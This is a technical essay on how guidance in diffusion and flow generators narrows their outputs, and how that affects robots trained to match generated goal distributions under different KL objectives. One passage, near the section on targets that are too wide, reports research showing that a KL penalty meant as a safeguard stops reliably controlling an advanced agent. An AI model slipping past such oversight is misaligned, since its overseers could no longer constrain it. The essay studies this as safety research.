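Li and colleagues compared two generations of Stable Diffusion by generating four pictures for each of 500 varied prompts. Version 1.4, at a guidance scale of 7.5, had a mean Vendi score of 2.51 out of a possible 4. Version 3.5 Medium, at a slightly lower scale of 7, scored 1.80. Its CLIPScore was higher, 34.0 against 32.3. Something other than the scale must have narrowed the newer model, perhaps its training data or its more detailed captions. So a designer who upgrades the generator but keeps the same scale can end up with a considerably narrower goal.

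In *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured variety in several recent flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models and learn a direct path from noise to picture. Each model generated eight pictures for each of 553 short prompts about objects. FLUX.1-dev, at its default scale of 3.5, had a mean Vendi score of 2.77 out of 8. Eight pictures would get this score if every pair had a similarity of a little over 0.7. Qwen-Image scored 3.50 and Sana 1.5 scored 1.93.

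These figures are useful mainly for comparisons within one paper, because the papers measure similarity differently. Lee and colleagues report a Vendi score of 4.25 out of 5 for Stable Diffusion 3, which would make it look almost perfectly varied, but their own sample pictures from the model show nearly the same clothes and background.

Video has been studied less. Bhat and colleagues leave it to future work, as do Li and colleagues, who call collapse in video generation a critical bottleneck. If an agent imitated generated video, the width of its goal distribution would be even harder to check, because each sample takes more compute to generate and samples can vary in movement as well as layout.

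### Which variants disappear first

In simple cases, guidance removes the rarest variants. Lee and colleagues built a two-dimensional distribution with eight clusters on an inner ring, which together held 80% of the probability, and eight on an outer ring, which held the other 20%. The guided samples gathered on the inner ring, and none landed on the outer one.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, studied groups of people instead of clusters. They found that the majority group's share of FLUX.2's pictures grew with the guidance scale, and they split the error into the model's own bias and the bias that guidance adds. For example, if two groups should appear equally often, but the majority makes up 60% of the pictures without guidance and 75% with it, the model's own bias is 10 percentage points and guidance adds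 15. Earlier researchers had corrected models at one scale, and Kim and colleagues show that such a model drifts from its intended shares when the user changes the scale.

They also prove that each group's share in the tilted distribution stays fixed if the implicit classifier's values for the prompt have the same distribution within each group. Otherwise, the group that fits the prompt better by the classifier's estimate gains share, even if it is the minority. Suppose 80% of the pictures for "an engineer" show men. If 60% of unprompted pictures of people show men, the tilted formula at γ = 3 raises the men's share to 97%. If 90% do, it lowers the share to 44%, because women are more common with the prompt (20%) than without it (10%).

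Other sampler settings matter too. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained models on deliberately biased data, including handwritten digits in which each digit usually had its own colour. They expected stronger guidance to amplify such a bias, because it steers samples towards the average picture of a class. In their tests, sampler settings could amplify or reduce the bias of a fixed model.

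Roos and colleagues warn that many claims that generators amplify stereotypes rest on comparing the pictures with real-world statistics instead of the training data. In one study they review, much of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion disappeared once the researchers accounted for the training captions being more detailed than the short test prompts. But people would also use short prompts to state a goal, so for an agent the shift is real whatever its cause.

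Teotia and colleagues found that, at a guidance scale of 7.5, every model they tested produced mostly wooden tables, passenger aeroplanes and perched birds, and very few glass tables, military aeroplanes or flying birds. They didn't repeat this at lower scales, so guidance may not be the cause. In a version of Meta's model trained on a public data set, the imbalances in the pictures correlated strongly (0.85) with those in the training data. Flying birds were an exception because they were fairly common in the training data, but the model seldom drew them unless asked.

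### Attempts to restore variety

Lowering the scale restores variety but brings back poor pictures and, in the desk example, untidy desks. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get varied pictures at a high scale.

Condition-annealed sampling adds random noise to the prompt's encoding. The noise is strong at first and fades to nothing before sampling ends, so each sample begins with a slightly different prompt.

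Interval guidance applies the guidance rule only at intermediate noise levels and uses plain conditional sampling before and after. Jin and colleagues recommend a schedule that follows the same idea.

Particle guidance denoises a whole batch together and pushes each picture away from the others at every step.

The remaining approach changes the starting noise and leaves the sampler alone. Li and colleagues compare the network's first rough guess at the finished picture with the prompt and without it. A large difference U between the guesses means a strong pull towards what is typical of the prompt. They draw starting noise z from a distribution proportional to

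exp( −τU(z) − ½‖z‖² )

where the second term is the usual bell curve and τ sets how strongly to avoid such places. One small random step is enough, and adds about 3% to the running time. Lee and colleagues instead adjust a batch of starting points together until the first guesses differ as much as possible.

Bhat and colleagues ran several of these methods on FLUX.1-dev, with the 553 prompts described above.

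| Sampler | Vendi score (at most 8) | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2.77 | 32.4 |
| Interval guidance | 2.88 | 32.5 |
| Particle guidance | 3.16 | 32.2 |
| Optimised starting noise | 3.46 | 32.0 |
| Condition-annealed sampling | 7.31 | 18.1 |

On a second set of longer prompts, condition annealing raised the Vendi score from 2.35 to 7.05, close to the maximum, and cut CLIPScore from 33.7 to 17.6. An image paired with an unrelated caption scores about that low, so the added variety came from images that didn't match the prompt. If the prompt described a tidy desk, a robot that matched such samples would have a very broad goal that rarely involved tidy desks.

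The failure probably comes from poor tuning. When Li and colleagues applied condition annealing to Stable Diffusion 3.5, even their strongest setting lowered CLIPScore only from 34.0 to 33.4, and the Vendi score rose from 1.81 to 2.07 out of 4. The noise level has to suit the size of the numbers in each model's prompt encoding. Other methods also need different settings for different models. In *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026), one method needed strengths of 4,000 to 6,000 on FLUX.1-dev and ten times as much on a FLUX.2 model. Ignoring the prompt doesn't guarantee variety. On FLUX.2-Klein, a small and fast model, annealing cut CLIPScore to 19 while the Vendi score rose only from 2.14 to 2.42, and the pictures scored as more alike than before on a measure trained on human judgements.

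The methods that kept to the prompt gained much less. On FLUX.1-dev they improved by up to about 0.7, less than the typical difference between prompts, which is about 1.

A higher Vendi score also doesn't necessarily make the samples more useful. Lee and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to recognise 37 breeds of cat and dog from one real photograph of each, plus 16 generated ones. With ordinary samples from Stable Diffusion 3, the classifier reached 52.2% accuracy. An earlier method for optimising the starting noise raised the Vendi score but gave 51.7% accuracy. Their own method gave 54.2%, but the advantage disappeared once the classifier had eight real photographs per breed.

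For an agent that matches a distribution, I would expect the larger problem to be proportions.

Particle guidance and the joint adjustment of starting noise force the pictures in a batch to differ, so the samples are not independent. If plain sampling leaves one desk in ten untidy, a batch of eight that must all differ will probably include an untidy desk more often than eight independent samples would. This doesn't matter to a person choosing a favourite, but the agent copies the proportions. Interval guidance at least keeps the samples independent. The tables in Bhat et al. and Li et al. include no samples at γ = 1, so their results can't show whether any method brings the proportions back towards p(x|c).

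### Generators with a built-in sharpness

Some generators don't let the user undo guidance. Black Forest Labs trained FLUX.1-dev by guidance distillation, with the guidance scale as an input to the network. Users can set the scale to 1, but this only gives the network's approximation of unguided sampling, and its accuracy depends on how well the network was trained at that value.

FLUX.2-Klein-4B makes a picture in four steps and doesn't use guidance, so Bhat and colleagues run it with the scale set to 0. This setting makes the sampler skip the guidance formula, whereas γ = 0 in the formula itself would ignore the prompt. On the 553 prompts, the model had a lower Vendi score than FLUX.1-dev (2.14 against 2.77) and a higher CLIPScore (33.8 against 32.4). Guidance usually reduces variety and improves agreement with the prompt, so the model may have learned both effects from a guided teacher,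 although training a model to work in so few steps can also reduce variety. Either way, a generator that runs without guidance isn't necessarily sampling from p(x|c).

Interval guidance does not work on such a model because there is no guidance to switch off. Methods that don't adjust guidance still work. Bhat and colleagues push apart the internal features of the pictures in a batch during the first fifth of the denoising, then pass them through the same layer of the network again to keep them realistic. This raised the Vendi score of FLUX.2-Klein-4B to 2.73 and lowered its CLIPScore by 0.5.

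Users can't do even this with closed commercial generators, because they can't access the network's features or its starting noise. Kapelyukh and colleagues used DALL-E 2 to generate the goal pictures for their table-laying robot. It didn't let users set a guidance scale, which may be why they don't report one. The company that runs such a service chooses the sharpness, presumably to please people who want one good picture, and can change it without telling anyone.

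The user can still sort and reweight the samples. Suppose a closed generator puts the books in the drawer in 1% of its pictures and the user wants 10%. Keeping every drawer picture and discarding most of the others raises the share to 10%, but collecting a hundred drawer pictures takes about 10,000 samples. Reweighting fails for an outcome that never appears. If none of 300 samples shows the books in the drawer, the generator's true rate for that outcome is probably below 1% and could be zero.

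Naming the missing outcome in the prompt takes less effort, and the designer can then mix the prompts in any proportion. Teotia and colleagues found that models which hardly ever drew a glass table unprompted could draw one when prompted. But the models they tested handled absence badly, drawing pillows when prompted for a bed without them. Most also confused "open" with "closed" when the prompt specified one of them. Tidying consists largely of removing and closing things, so a designer would have to check the pictures from each prompt before giving them to a robot.

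## How an agent responds to a target that is too narrow or too wide

Suppose a designer gives a robot a batch of generated pictures of tidy desks as its target distribution. Whether the width of that distribution matters depends on the robot's objective. The width has almost no effect under one common objective but is part of the goal under another.

### Evidence objectives and divergence objectives

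*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control*, by Millidge, Seth and Buckley, compares evidence objectives with divergence objectives. An agent with an evidence objective maximises only E[log target(x)], while an agent with a divergence objective also maximises entropy, because it minimises the mode-seeking KL.

At γ = 3, the most probable outcome under the tilted target for the desk is the stack, with 50%. A robot that always stacks the books scores ln 0.50 = −0.69 nats on the evidence objective (one nat is about 1.44 bits), which is better than the −0.89 nats for a robot that reproduces the target exactly. Always stacking would remain the best choice even if the target were much flatter, as long as the stack was still the most probable outcome. The divergence objective reverses the ranking, since the exact match has a divergence of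 zero and constant stacking has a divergence of 0.69 nats.

The paper illustrates this with a target made of two bell-shaped peaks, centred on 1 and 4, where the second is narrower and taller. The agent could produce any pair of bell curves. With the evidence objective, it put all its probability into an extremely sharp spike at the target's highest point, while with the divergence objective it reproduced both peaks almost exactly.

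People sometimes behave like the second agent. When one option is rewarded 90% of the time and another 10%, a maximiser always chooses the first, but experimental subjects often choose the second about one time in ten, which lowers their success rate from 90% to 82%. Millidge, Seth and Buckley suggest that these subjects are minimising a divergence, and that the extra exploration may be useful in a changing environment. But their explanation assumes a target of 90% and 10%. Exponentiating the reward rates, the usual way to convert rewards to probabilities, gives the better option only 69%. Reaching 90% requires first multiplying the rewards by about 2.7, and the explanation doesn't specify this scale.

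Training an agent to match a distribution takes more than ordinary reward learning. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) uses a reward of log target(x) − log achieved(x), which changes as the agent's behavior changes. If a robot stacks the books 80% of the time against a target of 50%, and shelves them 10% of the time against a target of 30%, stacking earns −0.47 and shelving earns +1.10. The robot then shelves more often, which shrinks the reward for shelving. Each round of training has a deterministic solution, so the method keeps all the past policies and picks one at random at the start of each episode. The mixture matches the target, although any single policy in it may do the same thing every time.

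### Does strong guidance bring the maximiser back?

Millidge, Seth and Buckley note that the two objectives become identical when the target is highly peaked, and strong guidance usually makes a target more peaked. A high guidance scale can therefore make a matching agent act roughly like the maximiser that Millidge wanted to avoid in *Don't argmax distribution match* (2022). This is possible, but both premises need qualifying.

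A matching agent acts much like a maximiser only when its target is sharply peaked. If it always produces the most probable outcome, it incurs a penalty of −log of that outcome's probability. For the desk, this penalty is 0.69 nats at γ = 1 and γ = 3, 0.43 at γ = 7.5 and 0.05 at γ = 20. The smaller the penalty, the less the agent gains by doing anything else. At γ = 7.5 a matching robot still shelves the books only 65% of the time, so with these four states it takes an unusually high scale to make the robot act much like a maximiser. A lower scale is enough if the rare colour-sorted desk from the earlier example is added. One outcome then has 84% of the probability at γ = 7.5, and the penalty for always producing it is only 0.17 nats.

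Guidance does not always make targets sharply peaked. Pfrommer and colleagues cite a proof that guidance lowers entropy for mixtures of bell curves, but in their own model the collapse is bounded, and their image generators kept some variety even at γ = 12. The tilted distribution, which is proportional to p(x) · p(c|x)^γ, can also stay wide at very large γ, because it approaches p(x) restricted to the outcomes with the highest p(c|x). If a thousand arrangements tied for the highest p(c|x) under the implicit classifier, all of them would remain in their unprompted proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar result for a yes-or-no test, where the sharpest target keeps every output that passes. A trained network's estimates rarely tie exactly, so in practice the limit is more likely to be a collapse to a few outcomes.

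At large γ, the revived maximiser would maximise the ratio p(x|c)/p(x), which is only the network's estimate of how well an outcome fits the prompt. If the network overestimates this ratio by 20% for some odd arrangement, the arrangement's weight before rescaling is 1.7 times too large at γ = 3 and 3.9 times too large at γ = 7.5. Pfrommer and colleagues summarise a proof from *What does guidance do?* that, for clusters with sharp edges, stronger guidance moves samples to the edge of the prompted region instead of its most probable part. A robot given those samples as goals would aim for extreme cases of tidiness.

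This maximiser is probably milder than the one in the Midas story, because its goal consists of pictures that the generator produces, whereas a reward function can give a high score to a state that nobody has drawn or imagined. This protection is weaker if the robot scores new states with the network's ratio, which may have large errors, instead of comparing them with the samples.

### What the desk costs

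The next table gives the two KL divergences, in nats, for each of three behaviors. The target is the tilted distribution, although a real guided sampler would usually produce a different one.

| Behaviour | γ = 3, mode-seeking | γ = 3, mode-covering | γ = 7.5, mode-seeking | γ = 7.5, mode-covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the plain prompted distribution | 0.49 | 0.13 | 2.01 | 0.34 |
| The same, but never untidy | 0.03 | infinite | 0.28 | infinite |
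| Always the most probable outcome | 0.69 | infinite | 0.43 | infinite |

Most of the mode-seeking divergence in the first row comes from the 10% of desks that the robot leaves untidy. At γ = 3, these desks contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.00038) = 0.56 nats, and the other three states together subtract 0.07. At γ = 7.5, the untidy desks contribute 1.85 nats. If the robot stops leaving desks untidy and keeps the other three states in the same proportions, the divergence at γ = 3 falls almost to zero. The designer would want this change, since guidance is meant to remove untidy desks.

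At γ = 7.5, however, 0.28 nats remain after no untidy desks are left. These come entirely from the balance between stack, shelf and drawer, which the user may not care about.

The mode-covering KL is barely affected by the untidy desks because it averages over the target, where they almost never occur. Its value in the first row comes mainly from the robot shelving the books too seldom. It becomes infinite for a robot that never leaves the desk untidy, because the target at γ = 7.5 still gives an untidy desk a probability of about one in a billion, which nobody would want a robot to act on.

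### A room with no shelf

Suppose the room has no shelf, so the robot can't reach the outcome that the target favours at γ = 7.5. Under the mode-seeking KL, its best response is to match the target with the shelf outcome removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves the general rule that, among distributions confined to an allowed set, the closest to a given distribution under this KL is that distribution conditioned on the set.

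| | γ = 1 | γ = 3 | γ = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked | 71% | 89% | 96% |
| In the drawer | 14% | 11% | 4% |
| Untidy | 14% | 0.07% | almost 0 |
| Cost that remains (nats) | 0.36 | 0.57 | 1.06 |

The robot cannot reduce the remaining loss, which is −log(1 − the shelf's share). This loss grows with the guidance scale because the target puts more of its probability on the shelf, the impossible outcome. The robot still behaves sensibly, but the shares now depend on how guidance weighted the second and third choices. The ratio of stack to drawer is 5 to 1 in the prompted distribution and 21 to 1 at γ = 7.5, a change that a designer who looked only at the most likely outcome would miss.

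The mode-covering KL is infinite whatever the robot does, so stacking the books scores no better than throwing them on the floor. The designer would have to remove the shelf pictures first or mention the missing shelf in the prompt.

*Fully Probabilistic Design for Optimal Transport* (2022) describes fully probabilistic design, a method from control theory in which the designer specifies an ideal distribution that need not be feasible. The solution is the feasible distribution with the smallest mode-seeking KL to that ideal. Hafner and colleagues similarly expect an agent with an unreachable target to settle into a "niche", the part of its environment where it can stay close to the target.

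### Too narrow

A target that is too narrow makes the agent work to remove harmless variation. The table shows how large this effect can get for the mug's sideways position. It gives the cost of leaving the mug with its plain prompted spread, a variance of 1 square centimetre, when the target has a smaller variance v. The mode-seeking cost is ½(1/v − 1 + ln v).

| Target | Variance | Mode-seeking cost | Mode-covering cost |
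|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, γ = 3 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Deterministic sampler, γ = 3 | 0.0625 | 6.1 | 0.92 |
| Deterministic sampler, γ = 7.5 | 0.0001 | about 4,100 | 4.0 |

If the mug and the books are independent, their penalties add up. At γ = 7.5, the penalty for leaving one desk in ten untidy is 2 nats under the tilted target, while the penalty for putting the mug a few millimetres off is 4,100 nats under the deterministic sampler's target. A robot that minimised the sum would put nearly all its effort into the mug.

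Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, measured how such penalties affect learning. They trained simulated robots to maximise a reward, with a KL penalty for departing from a reference distribution over actions derived from expert demonstrations. The gradient of the penalty grows as one over the reference's variance. In one experiment, the researchers fixed the reference's average action at a level that achieved 60% of the best performance and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and the robots earned less reward. Smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

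In another experiment, a simulated hand learned to open a door. All the references had the same average actions, which alone succeeded about 80% of the time, and differed only in their variance. The trained hand succeeded at most 20% of the time when the variances came from standard neural-network methods. It succeeded nearly always when they came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain far from its data. Giving the networks a minimum variance of about 0.01 did not solve the problem. They were overconfident in situations the expert had never been in, so the penalty kept the hand close to bad actions there. These references describe actions, not outcomes, and the agents had a separate reward, but the mode-seeking KL works the same way for a generated goal.

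A sharp target can also make an agent less varied than the target itself. Suppose a robot that practises all three tidy arrangements, in the target's proportions, leaves the desk untidy 7% of the time, while a robot that practises only one does so 2% of the time. At γ = 3, the varied robot has a loss of 0.30 nats and the best specialist, which stacks, has a loss of 0.74. At γ = 7.5, the varied robot's loss rises to 1.20, while a specialist that shelves has a loss of 0.74. The larger penalty for untidiness now outweighs the gain from matching the target's proportions.

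*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes this mechanism in language models trained on answers that are either valid or invalid. Its small example has five outputs, three of them valid. One candidate model gives valid outputs 93% of the time and keeps the right proportions among them. Another gives valid outputs 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output. Once the target is sharp enough, the second model is closer to it in mode-seeking KL. Going by the paper's numbers, this happens when the target gives invalid outputs a probability below about one in six million. The desk target at γ = 7.5 is sharper than that.

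If the target is so narrow that it gives an outcome zero probability, the mode-seeking KL is infinite for any agent that sometimes produces that outcome. Truncation creates such zeros, and so does estimating the target from a batch of pictures that happens to contain no drawer. A robot that uses the drawer once in a thousand attempts then has the same infinite KL as one that always throws the books on the floor, so the objective can't rank them.

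### Too wide

To match the plain prompted distribution, a robot must leave one desk in ten untidy. If it tidies every desk, its mode-seeking KL is 0.11 nats and its mode-covering KL is infinite. A robot that could tidy perfectly would therefore have a reason to leave some desks untidy on purpose.

The penalty of 0.11 nats is small, but many other considerations also favour leaving the desk untidy. Suppose the robot assigns an effort penalty of 2 nats to tidying and none to leaving the desk alone. Minimising the KL plus the expected effort multiplies each target probability by e^(−effort) and rescales. The robot would then leave the desk untidy 45% of the time at γ = 1 but only 0.3% of the time at γ = 3, so moderate guidance helps considerably to preserve the goal in this example.

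An agent that produces the same outcome every time incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the outcome's probability under the target. For the untidy desk, this penalty is 2.3 nats at γ = 1, 7.9 at γ = 3 and 20.8 at γ = 7.5. If the agent is also pursuing a reward, a vague target penalizes it only slightly for bad outcomes.

A common safeguard is to penalise an agent's KL divergence from a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove that this penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when the model is a Bayesian predictor. They considered present systems too weak to fail in exactly this way, but they fine-tuned a language model and found signs that the result is relevant in practice. An image generator is also a predictive model, trained to give some probability to whatever its data might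 contain. The result doesn't directly cover generated goals, but it is a reason not to rely on a broad predictive target alone to control a strong optimiser.

### Rewards have a width as well

A sceptic could say that none of this is peculiar to generated goals, because the scale of a reward matters in the same way once training includes a KL penalty. This is correct, and the two cases even share a formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the usual objective for training language models on human preferences,

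E[r(x)] − β · KL(achieved ‖ prior)

where r is the reward, the prior is the model before this training, and β is the strength of the penalty. The best achievable distribution is

optimum(x) ∝ prior(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Maximising the objective is the same as minimising the mode-seeking KL to this optimum. If the prior is the unprompted distribution p(x), the reward is log [p(x|c)/p(x)] and β = 1/γ, the optimum becomes

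p(x) · [p(x|c)/p(x)]^γ

which is the tilted distribution. For the desk, the rewards are 0.92 for the stack, 1.10 for the shelf, 0.69 for the drawer and −1.87 for the untidy desk. With β = 1/3, training would lead to the γ = 3 target. Doubling every reward would lead to γ = 6, although the doubled rewards rank the outcomes identically.

Without the penalty, the scale of the reward has no effect, because the optimum is always the single best output. Korbak and colleagues argue that this collapse to one output would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect. They concede that for a translation or a summary, people may want only the best output. The same could well be true of a tidy desk, since the user sees only one arrangement at a time. In that case, variety is useful mainly as protection against a mistaken target.

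Changing the direction of the KL penalty doesn't remove the dependence on scale. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows that the contrast between mode-seeking and mode-covering KL does not simply carry over to penalties on a reward, because the choice of penalty also changes which distribution is optimal. The paper finds that both directions tend to specify concentrated targets when the penalty is weak and all correct answers earn equal rewards.

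*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective of maximising expected reward. A KL penalty only counteracts this objective, so the penalty needs careful tuning. The paper's alternative divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the agent learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Two ways of clearing a desk with rewards of 2.0 and 1.9 would get 51% and 49%, and multiplying both rewards by 100 would not change these shares. The dependence on scale therefore comes from the exponential conversion of rewards into probabilities, and a designer could choose a different conversion.

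The sceptic's point means that a designer who returns to rewards still has to decide how wide the target should be. In practice, though, β fixes the optimum exactly, even if training falls short of it. With a guided sampler, the designer has to measure the distribution it draws from, even when γ is known.

### Noise in the world

A target's precise width can matter even for real robots, which slip and drop things and so can't match any target exactly. Hafner and colleagues point out that where the entropy of what happens is constant, matching reduces to maximising the probability of outcomes under the target. This covers an agent whose own choices add no variety to the noise. A robot that randomly alternates between the shelf and the stack does change the entropy, even if its hand is unsteady, so the reduction doesn't apply to it.

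Suppose the robot's hand scatters its placements of the mug with a variance of 0.25 square centimetres wherever it aims. If the target has a variance of 1, the robot can match it by deliberately varying its aim with a variance of 0.75. For the tilted target at γ = 3, which has a variance of 0.40, it varies its aim with a variance of 0.15. The deterministic sampler's target has a variance of 0.0625, which is less than the hand's scatter, so the robot does best by aiming for the exact centre every time. With noise, the robot therefore starts to act as a maximiser once the target is narrower than its own scatter, before the target has shrunk to a point.

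Noise also changes which outcomes the robot attempts. Suppose one attempt in five to shelve the books fails and leaves the desk untidy, while stacking and using the drawer always work. A robot that minimises the mode-seeking KL would attempt the shelf 24% of the time at γ = 3 but only 5% of the time at γ = 7.5, even though the shelf is the most probable outcome in the target and its share rises from 43% to 65%. This happens because the penalty for the failures grows faster than the preference for the shelf as the target sharpens.

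### Turning a few samples into a density

Computing the mode-seeking KL requires the target probability of whatever the robot does, but a generator supplies samples, not probabilities. Reinforcement learning usually has the opposite problem. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) sets aside the mode-covering KL for training language models to reason because it requires samples from the target, which are intractable to obtain there. With a generated goal, samples are easy to get, but the target density has to be estimated from them, and the estimate has its own width.

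In a batch of 20 pictures of the desk, the drawer will be missing 12% of the time at γ = 1, 27% at γ = 3 and 73% at γ = 7.5. Statisticians often add one to every count to avoid zeros. With four states, an untidy desk that never appeared then gets a probability of 1/24, or about 4%, whereas the tilted distribution gives it 0.04% at γ = 3 and practically nothing at γ = 7.5. The matching robot would leave one desk in 24 untidy because of the added count, despite the guidance. Even with 300 pictures, the added count gives the untidy desk a probability of 0.3%.

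Something similar happens with continuous quantities. The usual method, kernel density estimation, replaces each sample with a small bell curve, which adds the bell curve's variance to that of the samples. If each bell curve has a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, the deterministic sampler's target for the mug has a variance of 0.31 square centimetres at γ = 3 and 0.25 at γ = 7.5, although the variances of the samples themselves differ by a factor of about 500.

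A common rule of thumb sets the width of the bell curves to the samples' standard deviation times n^(−1/(d+4)), for n samples with d features. For 20 samples with one feature, this adds 30% to the variance, which is small compared with the effect of guidance. For 300 pictures with 2,048 features each, it nearly doubles the variance in every direction.

So the estimate can easily affect the width more than the guidance scale does, particularly with small batches. But smoothing can't undo guidance, because it spreads probability around the samples the generator drew. It can't move an overshot average back or identify good arrangements missing from the samples. It also adds probability to good and bad outcomes alike, which is how the untidy desk got its 4%.

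Improving the estimator may help more than adding data. When Rudner and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, a Gaussian process fitted to one expert demonstration of 1,000 data points worked as well as one fitted to 15 demonstrations. Its estimated variance grew where data were missing, so its predictions did not narrow to a single action where there were no examples.

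## Experiments with agents that use guidance or generated targets

Nobody has published an experiment in which a robot matches a distribution of pictures generated with guidance, but there are experiments with parts of this setup. Some agents take generated video as their goal. Others have no goal picture but choose actions with a guided sampler, which shows how guidance affects behaviour.

### RLZero

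RLZero, which Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues presented in *RLZero* (2024), comes closest to Millidge's proposal. A user types a prompt such as "do lunges", and about 25 seconds later a simulated body performs it, without any training on that prompt. The system works in three steps:

1. A video model turns the prompt into a short clip of the body moving.
2. A program replaces each frame with the most similar real observation from several million that the researchers recorded while the body explored without any reward. It compares short runs of frames, usually three, because a single frame doesn't show speed.
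3. The system selects a policy, a rule for choosing actions, whose states should match those in the replaced frames. The policy comes from a network trained beforehand on the same recordings, which can supply a near-optimal policy for any reward without further training.

The second step limits the problem of impossible targets, such as a shelf in a room that has none, because the target contains only states that the body has been in. Those states may still come in an order that the body can't follow.

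For the third step, Sikchi and colleagues start from the mode-seeking KL and split it into two parts:

KL(achieved ‖ target) = −E[log (target(s) / recorded(s))] + KL(achieved ‖ recorded)

Here s is a state, E is the average over the agent's states, and "recorded" is the distribution of states in the recordings. The first part is an ordinary reward with its sign reversed. The second part keeps the agent near the recordings and also contains the bonus for variety. The experiments leave out the second part, on the grounds that the available policies can't stray far from the recordings anyway. They also use the ratio itself instead of its logarithm.

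This leaves a reward to maximise. Suppose the shares in the desk recordings matched the unprompted ones and the shares in the video matched the prompted ones. The shelf would have the highest ratio of prompted to unprompted share, so an unconstrained agent would choose it every time. Guidance has the same result at very large scales. A walking body has less freedom because it must pass through many states to keep walking, but in practice RLZero is closer to a maximiser than its derivation suggests.

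The width of the target also has little opportunity to affect the result. The target affects the selected policy only through the averages of 128 learned features over the matched frames, so a narrow target and a wide one with the same averages give the same policy. The video model, a small recurrent network with 43 million parameters, uses the mean of its predicted state at each step instead of a random draw, so a prompt should produce the same clip every time. The target therefore contains the different poses in one lunge, but not different ways of lunging. The model has no guidance scale, and the main experiments don't sweep one.

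Sikchi and colleagues tested RLZero on 25 prompts across four simulated bodies, with five runs of each. GPT-4o, a language model, compared each result with that of a baseline agent trained on a reward for resembling the prompt, and rated RLZero better in 83.2% of comparisons. GenRL, the earlier method from which RLZero takes its approach to generating video, was rated better than the same baseline in 76.8%. The gap amounts to 8 of 125 comparisons and could easily be chance, and the two methods were not compared directly. RLZero's speed advantage is much clearer, because GenRL has to train a new policy for each prompt, which takes three to five hours.

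The researchers also chose the prompts partly based on what the video model could generate. It failed on "kick" for a two-legged walker and on "raise hand while standing in place" for a stick figure, and small changes in wording affected the clips. The matching step sometimes matched frames by their background, or confused the walker's head with its legs because they look alike. A person can easily spot these failures by watching the clip and the matched frames. Mapping the prompt straight to a policy, without the video, cut the win rate on the seven walker prompts from 91.4% to 65.7%.

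A second measure in the paper, the distribution-matching return, averaged 295 for RLZero and 246 for GenRL. It sums the ratio of target to recorded probability over the states the agent visits. An agent could raise it by staying in the few states with the highest ratios, so a high return doesn't mean the agent reproduced the whole target.

### Guidance on a robot's actions

In *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023) varied the guidance scale and recorded what an agent did. They had 566 recordings of people controlling a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. Each person carried out four of seven tasks, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. A diffusion model learned to generate the arm's next action from the current observation, which took the place of a prompt.

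This experiment therefore applied guidance to the policy. The arm had no goal picture and was meant to reproduce the distribution of the people's behaviour. The table converts the paper's w to γ and adds the entropy of the first task, counting "other or failure" as one outcome. Each robot row covers 300 attempts.

| γ | Completed four tasks | Microwave first | Kettle first | Bottom burner first | Other or failure | Entropy (bits) |
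|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 62.3% | 29.7% | 7.3% | 0.7% | 1.27 |
| 2 | 61% | 57.3% | 30.0% | 12.7% | 0.0% | 1.36 |
| 5 | 45% | 52.7% | 28.3% | 17.0% | 2.0% | 1.55 |
| 9 | 8% | 24.0% | 26.7% | 24.7% | 25.6% | 2.00 |
| People | 98% | 58.3% | 31.6% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 1.31 |

Raising w from 0 to 8 (γ from 1 to 9) cut the share of attempts that completed four tasks from 0.63 to 0.08 and more than tripled the share that began with the bottom burner, which people seldom chose first. At γ = 2, the first choices were slightly closer to people's than without guidance, but with 300 attempts the improvement may be due to chance.

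As with the mug on the left-handed person's desk, guidance raised the entropy until the four categories were almost equally common. Failures account for part of the increase at γ = 9, but the shares of the three named tasks also became nearly equal. Someone who measured only entropy might have concluded that strong guidance had expanded the range of tasks the robot could do, but its main effect was to cause failures.

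Unusual actions became more common because of the implicit classifier, which here estimates how likely the current observation is, given the action. An action that the arm takes in many situations is weak evidence of which situation the arm is in, so guidance makes that action less likely. Pearce and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent makes three moves. It goes straight on the first and third moves. On the second, it goes straight 90% of the time and turns right 10%.

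Across all three moves, "straight" makes up 29 actions in 30 and "right" makes up 1 in 30. At the junction, the observation multiplies the probability of turning right by 0.1 ÷ (1/30) = 3 and that of going straight by 0.9 ÷ (29/30) = 0.93. Under the tilted formula, the agent turns right 26% of the time at γ = 2, 54% at γ = 3 and 92% at γ = 5. Turning right is no better than going straight, and its probability rises only because right turns occur nowhere else.

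An odd choice in image generation spoils one picture, which the user can delete. The arm makes up to 280 choices in a row, and one bad action can put it in a position that never appears in the human demonstrations, where the network's predictions are less reliable. This probably explains why completion collapsed even though the kettle's share hardly changed.

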